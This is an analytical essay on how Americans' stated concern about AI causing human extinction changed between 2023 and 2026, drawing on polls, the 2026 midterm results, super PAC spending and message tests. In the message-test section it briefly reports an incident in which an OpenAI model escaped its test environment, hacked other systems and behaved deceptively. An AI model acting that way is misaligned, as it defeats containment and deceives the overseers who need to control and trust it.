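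The early polls covered adults, while the later ones covered only adult citizens. This probably matters little, because YouGov also polled adult citizens in April 2023 and again found 46%. Question order is more likely to have affected the results. In April 2023, the extinction question was the third of three. In March 2025, YouGov asked it last among its AI questions, after asking about 15 other possible harms and whether respondents knew anyone who had lost work because of AI. The March 2025 respondents also answered 103 questions that YouGov did not report with the results, so the published questions don't show everything they had been thinking about.

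In April 2026 YouGov again asked about extinction last, but this time after questions on conscious machines, legal responsibility for AI content that encourages people to harm themselves, and whether to trust AI with deadly force. Answering these grim questions first could easily account for the two-point rise since June 2025, which is also well within the range of chance.

### Could the spring 2025 rise be luck?

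For 37% of 1,132 people, the simple formula gives a margin of 2.8 points before weighting. A common approximation for the design effect is one plus the square of the weights' standard deviation (when their mean is one). For March 2025, YouGov gives a standard deviation of 0.921:

$$1 + 0.921^2 \approx 1.85, \qquad 2.8 \times \sqrt{1.85} \approx 3.8$$

If the weights in June were about as uneven, the margin for 43% of 1,112 people was 4.0 points. The margin for the difference is then

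$$m_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{3.8^2 + 4.0^2} \approx 5.5$$

A rise of six points is just outside this range. If opinion had not changed, two such polls would differ by that much about once in 30 tries. Rounding makes this result less certain, because the unrounded difference could be anywhere from five to seven points, and five would be inside the margin.

Responses to another question from the same months show why two polls aren't enough to establish a trend. In a March 2025 YouGov poll, 30% of Americans expected AI to have positive effects on society. YouGov's *AI Uses* (2025) put the share at 36% in late April, a rise as large as the one in concern about extinction, but by the end of June it was 26%. Either Americans briefly became more hopeful that spring, or one of the samples was unusual.

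Averaging neighboring polls reduces this problem. Concern about extinction averaged 36.5% across the December 2024 and March 2025 polls and 44% across the June 2025 and April 2026 polls. The difference is 7.5 points, with a margin of error of about 3.9 points, so concern almost certainly rose after March 2025, probably by between 4 and 11 points. Averaging can't correct for the change in question order, though. The series also has no poll between June 2025 and April 2026, so it can't show how concern changed in the second half of 2025.

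### Everyday worries in the same polls

YouGov asked about many other effects of AI in these polls, so the same people answered questions about extinction and about daily life.

| Opinion | Dec. 2024 (%) | March 2025 (%) | June 2025 (%) | April 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | 36 | 37 | 43 | 45 |
| Expect negative effects on society | 34 | 40 | 47 | 46 |
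| Expect negative effects on own life | 22 | 28 | – | 28 |
| Have little or no trust in AI to make ethical decisions | 58 | 65 | 67 | 64 |
| Want AI much more regulated | 34 | 41 | – | 48 |
| Very concerned about deepfakes | – | 58 | 63 | 63 |
| Very concerned about dependence on technology | – | 45 | 50 | 49 |
| Very concerned about lost creativity and drive | – | 44 | 49 | 50 |
| Very concerned about less face-to-face contact | – | 41 | 46 | 47 |

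Between December 2024 and March 2025, people became more negative about AI in almost every respect except extinction. The shares who expected AI to harm society and to harm their own lives each rose six points, and distrust of AI's ethical decisions rose seven. The share who felt skeptical about advances in AI rose from 36% to 44%, and the share who felt overwhelmed rose from 11% to 17%. Concern about extinction rose one point, which YouGov described as little changed.

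In the spring it rose along with everything else. YouGov (2025) found that expectations of harm to society rose another seven points by June, and that the shares very concerned about deepfakes, dependence, lost creativity and less face-to-face contact each rose five points. After that, hardly any of these opinions changed much before April 2026.

This order suggests that Americans first turned against AI in general and then became more willing to say they were concerned about extinction. The evidence is not conclusive, because a one-point change between two polls of this size has a margin of error of more than five points, so concern about extinction could have started rising that winter without the polls detecting it.

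A fair comparison of how much each worry grew has to use the same answer for all of them. Most of the six-point rise in concern about extinction came from people who were "somewhat" concerned. From March to June, the share *very* concerned about extinction rose by two points, from 14% to 16%, compared with five points for each of the four everyday worries. But a small share tends to rise by fewer percentage points. Measured by odds, "very concerned" rose by about 17% for extinction and 22% or 23% for the others, a difference too small to show which grew faster. YouGov also singled out those four from a longer list, presumably because they had risen noticeably, so the average everyday worry may have grown less.

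YouGov published results for all 15 possible harms in both March 2025 and April 2026, so comparing those two polls avoids that selection. The share of people who were very concerned about each harm rose four points on average, from 45% to 49%. The share very concerned about extinction also rose four points, from 14% to 18%.

The result changes if we count everyone who was at least somewhat concerned. Concern about extinction rose eight points, but average concern about the 15 harms stayed at about 76%. Most people were already concerned about a typical harm, so fewer were left to persuade, and more of those already concerned became very concerned. Even so, everyday worries seem to have grown earlier than worry about extinction but not by more, which doesn't fit well with the view that they drove the 2025 rise by growing faster.

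Of the 15 harms, concern rose most about a decline in human oversight of decisions (47% to 57% very concerned) and worse mental health problems (33% to 43%). Researchers who expect extinction also worry about losing human oversight, but so might someone refused a loan by a computer. The mental health item is much closer to the chatbot suicides that Trippenbach and colleagues mentioned. In April 2026, YouGov showed each person ten of the harms at random, so about 730 people rated each one. The margin of error for a change is about six points, and only these two increases clearly exceeded it.

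People also became less likely to believe that AI is or will be more intelligent than they are. The usual argument for extinction depends on this belief, since it holds that AI will become far more intelligent than people and then act against them. In March 2025, 60% told YouGov that AI was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so. In April 2026, 54% did, while the share who called this "not likely at all" rose from 9% to 14%. If more Americans had come to accept the argument, these shares should have moved the other way. The six-point fall is barely outside the margin of error, however, and in 2026 people had just compared AI with professionals at tasks such as surgery and stand-up comedy, which may have reminded them of what it does badly.

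Fear of losing one's own job explains little of the rise. In five YouGov polls from July 2023 to April 2026, the share of workers concerned about losing their job or hours to AI stayed between 34% and 36%. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, while concern about extinction was rising. It rose to 41% by April 2026, too late to explain a change in spring 2025.

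On balance, these results fit a general worsening of attitudes toward AI better than a new conviction that it will kill everyone. Expectations of harm rose first, and fewer people thought AI would outsmart them. The main evidence against this reading is that concern about extinction grew at least as much as concern about most other harms, whereas a vague change of mood might be expected to affect concern about a remote danger less. But a general unease could have raised all these concerns together, and the correlations in Clearer Thinking's survey suggest that such unease lies behind them.

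### What other pollsters found when they repeated a question

The share of people telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Quinnipiac asks the same about people's daily lives, and the share answering "harm" rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. It was 53% in September 2026, after a month of warnings about rogue AI agents. The lack of a rise after those warnings suggests that fear of extinction does not determine whether people expect AI to harm them day to day.

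The largest change on any of these repeated questions was about jobs. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of adults who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, while the share expecting more opportunities fell from 13% to 7%. Much of that change may have happened by September 2025, because YouGov (2026) found no significant change in expectations for the number of American jobs between then and February 2026, when 63% expected fewer. This timing is approximate because the two pollsters worded their questions differently.

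The share of workers concerned about their own jobs still stayed near 35%. Pessimism about the economy could therefore have made people more negative about AI in general without making many more workers worry about their own jobs.

The results from Pew Research Center (2026) look quite different. Every year since 2021, it has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

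| Year | More concerned (%) | Equally concerned and excited (%) | More excited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Pew Research Center's series shows no rise in 2025. Nearly all of its increase took place between 2022 and 2023. The series is better evidence than YouGov's opt-in polls because Pew surveyed a random sample, with a margin of error of 1.6 points in June 2025.

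Some measures of Americans' worry about AI rose in 2025, but the best-sampled one did not. Differences between the questions may explain this. Pew asks whether people are more concerned or more excited, so someone who was already more concerned than excited and then became much more concerned would give the same answer as before. Someone with a good deal of both feelings can also remain in the middle category. In YouGov's own polls, 47% described themselves as "concerned" about advances in AI and 54% as "cautious" in both March 2025 and April 2026. Most of the questions on which opinion worsened asked about AI's effects on society, jobs or humanity. Americans therefore seem to have expected worse effects from AI without reporting a different balance of feelings about it.

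### Who became more concerned

If people became more willing to express concern about extinction because they had grown more negative about AI in general, that concern should have risen most in the groups whose views of AI worsened most. The table gives results from March 2025 and April 2026 to test this.

| Group | Concerned about extinction, 2025 (%) | Concerned about extinction, 2026 (%) | Expect harm to society, 2025 (%) | Expect harm to society, 2026 (%) |
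|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 27 | 43 | 26 | 44 |
| Aged 30–44 | 42 | 43 | 31 | 41 |
| Aged 45–64 | 41 | 48 | 47 | 49 |
| Aged 65 or over | 35 | 44 | 54 | 44 |
| Democrats | 38 | 52 | 41 | 51 |
| Independents | 38 | 38 | 42 | 44 |
| Republicans | 35 | 48 | 39 | 41 |

Young adults and Democrats fit the prediction. Among people under 30, concern about extinction rose by 16 points and expectations of harm to society rose by 18. Republicans don't fit it, since they became 13 points more concerned about extinction but only two points more likely to expect harm to society. People aged 30 to 44 don't fit it either, since they soured on AI by ten points while their concern about extinction barely changed. Each group had only about 200 to 430 members in each poll, so changes smaller than roughly nine to 12 points could plausibly be due to chance. A general souring on AI could still have caused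 most of the rise, but the subgroup results only partly support that explanation.

The change among young adults is large enough to take seriously, and Pew Research Center found something similar. In its series of polls, most of the rise in concern among people 30 and older came in the first two years, while concern among adults under 30 has kept rising. A national figure can therefore stay steady while opinion in one age group changes.

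National concern returned to roughly its 2023 level, but fewer young people and more old people were concerned than before. Among adults under 30, YouGov found that concern fell from 60% in April 2023 to 27% in March 2025, the lowest of any age group, then rose to 43% a year later. Among people 65 and older, it rose from 30% in 2023 to 44% in 2026. Many of the people concerned in 2026 had probably not been concerned in 2023.

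The rise was otherwise fairly even. From March 2025 to April 2026, concern about extinction rose nine points among both men and women, and eight to ten points in each of three income groups.

Growing use of AI might account for a little of the rise in concern. YouGov found that the share of Americans using AI tools at least weekly rose from 28% in March 2025 to 37% in April 2026. In 2023, people who used AI fairly often were 26 points more likely to be concerned about extinction than those who never used it. If that gap still held and nine people in 100 had gone from never using AI to using it often, concern would have risen by about two points, a quarter of the actual increase.

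Among people who used AI at least weekly, the share expecting it to harm society also rose, from 17% in March 2025 to 27% in June, according to YouGov. Half of these users still expected good effects. The rise in pessimism therefore wasn't limited to people who avoid AI.

### When liberals and conservatives parted

By September 2026, concern about extinction had come to differ by ideology. YouGov reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned, compared with 42% and 45% in 2023. At first sight, these figures suggest that liberals grew steadily more worried over the three years while conservatives' level of concern stayed about the same.

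Between March 2025 and April 2026, concern rose about equally among Democrats and Republicans. It went from 38% to 52% among Democrats and from 35% to 48% among Republicans, and did not change among independents. The parties were four points apart in April 2026, and chance alone could produce a gap of nearly ten. People who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 were also close to those who had voted for Donald Trump, at 52% and 47%.

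Party and ideology are not the same, so the liberals may have moved ahead earlier than these figures suggest. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of Democrats are liberals. If 61% of those liberals had already been concerned in April 2026, the remaining Democrats would have had to be at about 39% to give the total of 52%:

$$0.6 \times 61 + 0.4 \times 39 \approx 52$$

That is quite possible, as independents were at 38%. The same calculation for March 2025, when only 38% of Democrats were concerned, would put the remaining Democrats below 4%, which is not believable. So liberals must have reached 61% after March 2025, and may have risen partway or all the way to that level by April 2026.

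Other questions help date the split between Democrats and Republicans. When YouGov asked in August 2025 for the most likely causes of human extinction, Democrats were slightly less likely than Republicans to choose AI, though many Democrats used one of their three choices on climate change. In a YouGov poll begun in February 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race. That gap may have been an early sign of the split, but it was much smaller a few weeks later, when the question named AI.

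YouGov (2026) also found a small party gap at the end of May, when 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. The gap was much wider in mid-September on a different question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The two questions measure different opinions, and the one about risks could have shown a wider gap even if opinions had not changed. But together with the extinction series, these results make it likely that most of the split opened between April and September 2026.

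Conservatives' concern probably also changed between 2023 and September 2026, though it looks steady when only those two dates are compared. If they moved roughly as Republicans did, their concern fell after 2023, rose by about 13 points between March 2025 and April 2026, and then levelled off or fell slightly while liberals' concern kept growing.

Zaller's model would predict this pattern if people had begun to associate AI warnings with one party, but none of these polls tested whether they had. The split came too late to explain the 2025 rise in the national figures, and that rise was not confined to liberals.

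### The open-ended question over the same months

During 2025, concern about extinction rose by 7.5 points in the averaged YouGov polls, while mentions of technology in Gallup's most-important-problem question rose by at most slightly more than one point. Even if every additional person who named technology to Gallup was newly concerned about extinction, only about one in seven of the newly concerned would have named it. The real proportion must be smaller, since Gallup's category covers all technology. The YouGov rise may still be real, because the floor effect can keep Gallup mentions low even when concern grows.

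The Existential Risk Observatory found that more of its paid online volunteers named AI, without being given a list, when asked about human extinction. The same may be true of Americans generally, but they don't seem to think of AI much more often than before when asked about the country's problems.

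## Votes and political action as a test of stated concern

If many people gave real priority to the danger AI poses to humanity, some of them should be willing to give up something for it, such as money or a vote for a candidate they otherwise prefer. The midterm elections of November 3, 2026, were an imperfect test of this. Democrats won by a landslide, and the next morning Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. Hashim writes for Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, which had more reason than most publications to conclude that AI had decided the election.

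The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* gives AI a larger role, attributing the Democrats' victories at least partly to their use of voters' anxiety about AI and technology. The two judgments are compatible, since an issue can add a point or two to a party's margin without deciding most people's votes.

### What voters told pollsters on election day

PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters in the AP Voter Poll called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That left about three in ten for all other issues combined. Knox's *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (2026) reports that voters in NBC's exit poll were also most concerned with economic issues.

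In the 2026 exit polls, a majority of voters called AI data centers crucial or a major factor in their vote, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also puts the share at over half, but adds that data centers were not the most crucial issue. The television networks have long shared an exit poll, so both articles are probably reporting the same finding.

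In an NBC News poll in October, only 3% of voters called data centers the most important issue facing the country. Both results can be right, since AI's share fell just as steeply in pre-election polls that made people choose a top issue.

CBS News found that most voters who opposed a data center in their community backed Democrats, but this result alone doesn't support its conclusion that the opposition helped Democratic candidates. If 54% of all voters chose Democrats and nobody's view of data centers affected their vote, then 54% of the opponents would have chosen Democrats too. The same goes for Ohio, where CBS News (2026) reports that opponents of local data centers voted for the Democratic Senate candidate, Sherrod Brown, who won the state. Showing an effect would require comparing opponents with otherwise similar voters who didn't mind data centers.

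The result for Republicans is more informative because most of them also opposed having a data center nearby, yet they still mostly voted for Republican candidates. Evidently, for millions of people, this opposition did not outweigh party loyalty.

### Why a vote is a poor test of fear of extinction

In a simple version of the voting model that Wlezien drew on, a voter prefers the Democrat to the Republican when

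$$\sum_j b_j\,\bigl(|S_j - R_j| - |S_j - D_j|\bigr) > 0$$

Here *b* is the importance of issue *j* to the voter, *S* is the policy she wants, and *D* and *R* are the policies the Democrat and the Republican offer. If both candidates offer the same policy on AI safety, the two distances cancel and the term for that issue is zero, however large *b* is. Even if she cares about extinction more than anything else, she may have to choose between the candidates on another issue, such as health care.

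Many voters seem to have been in roughly that position. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that rated every sitting member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, and national security. Party predicted a member's position only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. So voters could learn a good deal from party labels about who would resist a data center, but little about who would do more to prevent a catastrophe.

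Newsweek also found that lawmakers with the most favorable records on AI were the most likely to lose. Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost when the article appeared, 13 were boosters. But without knowing the share of boosters among Republicans who kept similar seats, we can't tell whether their records contributed to their losses. The Senate figure is weaker still. Newsweek counts three of the five defeated Republican senators (60%) as boosters, but only two had booster scores, and the third is included because of the AI money spent on her behalf.

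### What candidates ran on

Data centers dominated the campaign's arguments about AI. According to an analysis reported by Semafor and quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026), Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran ads against technology companies or data centers. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans all had hard-line positions on data centers in their platforms.

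Even these campaigns were often about issues other than AI. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews unseated Senator Darline Graham after running advertisements that called her "Data Center Darline" and portrayed her as more interested in promoting the president's data center than in reducing people's living expenses. A voter could find that persuasive without having any opinion about AI. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) suggest in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that AI mattered to voters indirectly, through the economy, corruption and the feeling that government serves the wealthy.

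Newsweek lists data centers, President Trump's approval, affordability and corruption as the most discussed topics of the campaign. The list doesn't include jobs lost to AI, children's safety or extinction. Some advertisements against technology companies presumably dealt with jobs or with children's use of chatbots, and a parent who changed her vote because of one would have been voting on AI, but not on whether it might end humanity.

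Talking about data centers may not have won many votes either. Reason, a libertarian magazine that favors building them, cites an analysis in which Democrats who featured the issue in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. The magazine argues that Democrats gained little by attacking data centers because Republicans had turned against them too. The voting model also predicts little gain when both candidates take the same side. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more willing to try a new issue, in which case they would have done worse whatever they advertised.

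### Votes on data centers alone

Ballot measures let people vote on a single issue, whereas candidates differ on many. Voters in 41 local contests decided on data center restrictions such as bans and moratoriums, and they sided against data centers in nearly all of them. *Reason* counted two exceptions the day after the election, while *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts one, in Harwood, North Dakota.

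These votes were binding, so they are better evidence of what people want than poll answers are, but they are hardly better evidence of how high a priority people give it. Most people who voted on a measure had also come to vote for other offices, and the ballot raised the subject for them. They could support a ban without giving up anything else on the ballot. A ballot measure resembles a prompted poll question in both respects. Organizing the measures took far more effort, but the 41 places were presumably ones where a data center had already caused a dispute. And a vote against data centers, such as Edgewater, Florida's vote to write a ban into its city charter, need not reflect any view of AI.

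### Donations, letters and protests

By November 6, super PACs focused on AI had spent $72.3 million on the midterms. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate.) Gage reports that $27.9 million of this came from groups aligned with the technology industry and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules.

The larger sum does not measure public concern. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each to Leading the Future, the main industry network, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. Those gifts total more than both sides spent combined. On the other side, much of the money came from people in the AI business, and the AI company Anthropic funds the Public First network, which wants binding rules for the most advanced systems. Other groups on that side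 mainly object to who controls AI, and two of their backers are unions of teachers and professors.

The results of this spending suggest that party mattered more than AI. Gage names four Democrats and five Republicans whom Public First supported in the general election. All four Democrats won, but only one Republican did. Since the same network supported both groups for the same cause, the obvious explanation is the Democratic wave. In Florida's 25th district, Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future.

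Letters to Congress, petition signatures and attendance at protests would be better measures of ordinary people's concern, because each takes some time but little money. Anyone counting them would need to check what each was about. The people who protested outside the municipal building in Kenilworth, New Jersey, on October 21, for example, were objecting to a data center. Even a huge turnout would also be weak evidence of what the majority thinks. Most Americans who feared nuclear war in the 1980s did nothing about it, and if half of some 270 million American adults are concerned about AI and human survival, a march of a million people would include fewer than 1% of those concerned.

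### A mandate for regulation

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters backed limits on AI in the midterms and that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Public First similarly called the outcome "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

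Large majorities say they want the government to keep AI under control, but most voters did not choose their representatives for that reason. The defeats of Republicans backed by Public First also count against the claim that voters rewarded candidates who favored regulation. The polls also don't show which rules people want, since support for a pause depends heavily on whether the pollster also offers a slowdown as an option.

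A weaker version of the claim still holds despite these objections. Representatives can reasonably do what most of their constituents want even if few of those constituents voted on it. Hashim denies that AI decided the election but still expects it to change the law. He predicts a bill in early 2027 with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models, though President Trump would have to sign it.

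### A majority that politicians can ignore

Campaign professionals were more skeptical. Reason reports that just before the election, operatives from both parties told the *New York Post* that messages against data centers were performing poorly, and some candidates turned to other topics. On this view, people readily tell pollsters that they worry about AI, but politicians lose nothing by ignoring that worry. The view is more plausible if most answers about extinction are nonattitudes.

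In Punchbowl News' spring survey, only 6% of senior congressional aides expected AI to be among voters' top three issues. Aides may partly have named the issues their own party hoped to run on, since 55% of Democratic aides picked health care, compared with 20% of Republican aides. If so, neither party had yet made AI one of its campaign issues, as only 7% of Democratic aides and 5% of Republican aides picked it.

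But the aides were not reliable judges of voters' priorities. Only 5% of the aides included voting rights and protecting democracy among the top three issues, but in November about three in ten voters ranked the state of democracy first.

Data centers give politicians the best reason to be careful. Reason reports that they were barely an issue in 2025, and that a year later a majority of voters called them at least a major factor. Reason also argues that the 3% in NBC's October poll understates their importance, because people mainly object that data centers could raise electricity prices, and may have named the cost of living instead. That is plausible, but the argument doesn't help much with extinction, which few people would describe as a cost-of-living problem.

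The low priority voters give AI also leaves politicians freer than the skeptics suggest. If hardly any voters would punish a member of Congress for ignoring AI, the member could also regulate it without losing many votes. The decision would then depend on donors, companies and the member's own convictions.

### An opinion waiting for an event

A latent opinion has little effect on politics now but could have a large one if events drew attention to the issue. Jain holds roughly this view of AI, as his comparison with the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* suggests, though he said that anyone who "knows" the political implications of AI is lying. Trippenbach and colleagues also see "considerable latent interest" in AI, but they expect concerns about jobs and children, rather than extinction, to activate it.

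Until an event prompts people to act, a latent opinion looks the same as an empty one, because both produce high agreement in polls and few votes. The claim that concern is latent is therefore hard to test unless its supporters say what kind of event would prompt action and how soon people would respond.

Abortion is also a favorable comparison. Americans had argued about it for decades, and the two parties had taken opposite sides, so voters angry about the ruling knew whom to vote against. An AI disaster might make people just as angry, but they might not know whom to vote against, because the parties' records on safety are so similar. The parties could quickly diverge on safety after a disaster, though, because politicians would have an incentive to take sides.

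The rapid change in opinion on data centers shows that at least one AI issue can become important to voters within a year. But people could see the data centers being built and worry about their own bills. It is much less clear what would make the risk of extinction important to voters.

### Message tests

Two tests of campaign messages help to judge these views. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on July 28–29 and August 13 and 20, 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial while they listen, which records their reaction moment by moment. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that in the first round, participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe:

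- The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks.
- AI companies would have to report worrying incidents.
- They would need a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.
- The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips.
- States could pass their own safety laws if Congress did nothing.
- Citizens would have more say over data centers.

This is some of the best evidence that a politician could find support for regulation without persuading anyone about extinction. But the participants had just heard a case for regulation, and Engagious doesn't report how many there were or what share supported each policy. The participants didn't approve of everything they heard, since conservatives distrusted "more regulation" as a general idea and participants disbelieved many claims in a script about AI's benefits.

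Engagious also tried two ways of making a catastrophe seem plausible. In the first round, it cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Between the rounds, details emerged of what Engagious calls the Hugging Face incident (named after a company that hosts AI models), in which an OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. The second script described the incident instead of quoting executives, and Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". The firm also made other changes to the script, including an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not explain the whole effect.

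This gives Jain's view some support, since a real event apparently had an effect that expert warnings could not. But most participants had never heard of the incident before the focus group, even though an AI system had done something close to what researchers had warned about. An event has to be widely noticed before it can activate public opinion, and many alarming events in AI are technical incidents that most people never read about.

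Trippenbach and colleagues tested shorter messages on a larger sample. On October 20–21, 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans online about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They used a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each respondent answered 15 questions, and each question showed four messages at random and asked for the most and the least compelling. Every message therefore appeared about 3,500 times in all. A simple score for a message is

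$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times chosen as most compelling} - \text{times chosen as least compelling}}{\text{times shown}}$$

Messages about jobs scored highest. Those about children also did well, with all three performing about equally, and those about weapons of mass destruction did modestly. Respondents were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last overall. It did slightly better in the detailed results than the paper's abstract suggests, ranking worst or second worst in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

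MaxDiff is good at finding which message is stronger, because people can't rate everything highly. For the same reason, it can't show that a message has no effect. Each question produces one best and one worst choice, so the scores of all the messages must average about zero, and some would fall below zero even if all 18 were persuasive. Each theme also had only three messages, so one badly chosen message could lower its average a lot. In the mental health theme, a message about AI as a therapist pulled the average below zero, while the other two averaged zero. A different message about extinction, perhaps one built around a real incident, might have scored higher.

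The study aimed to find messages that would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but it recorded only their survey choices, not what they did afterward. Even job loss may be a less useful issue for campaigners than the scores suggest, because people in focus groups cared deeply about losing work to AI but rarely connected it with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.
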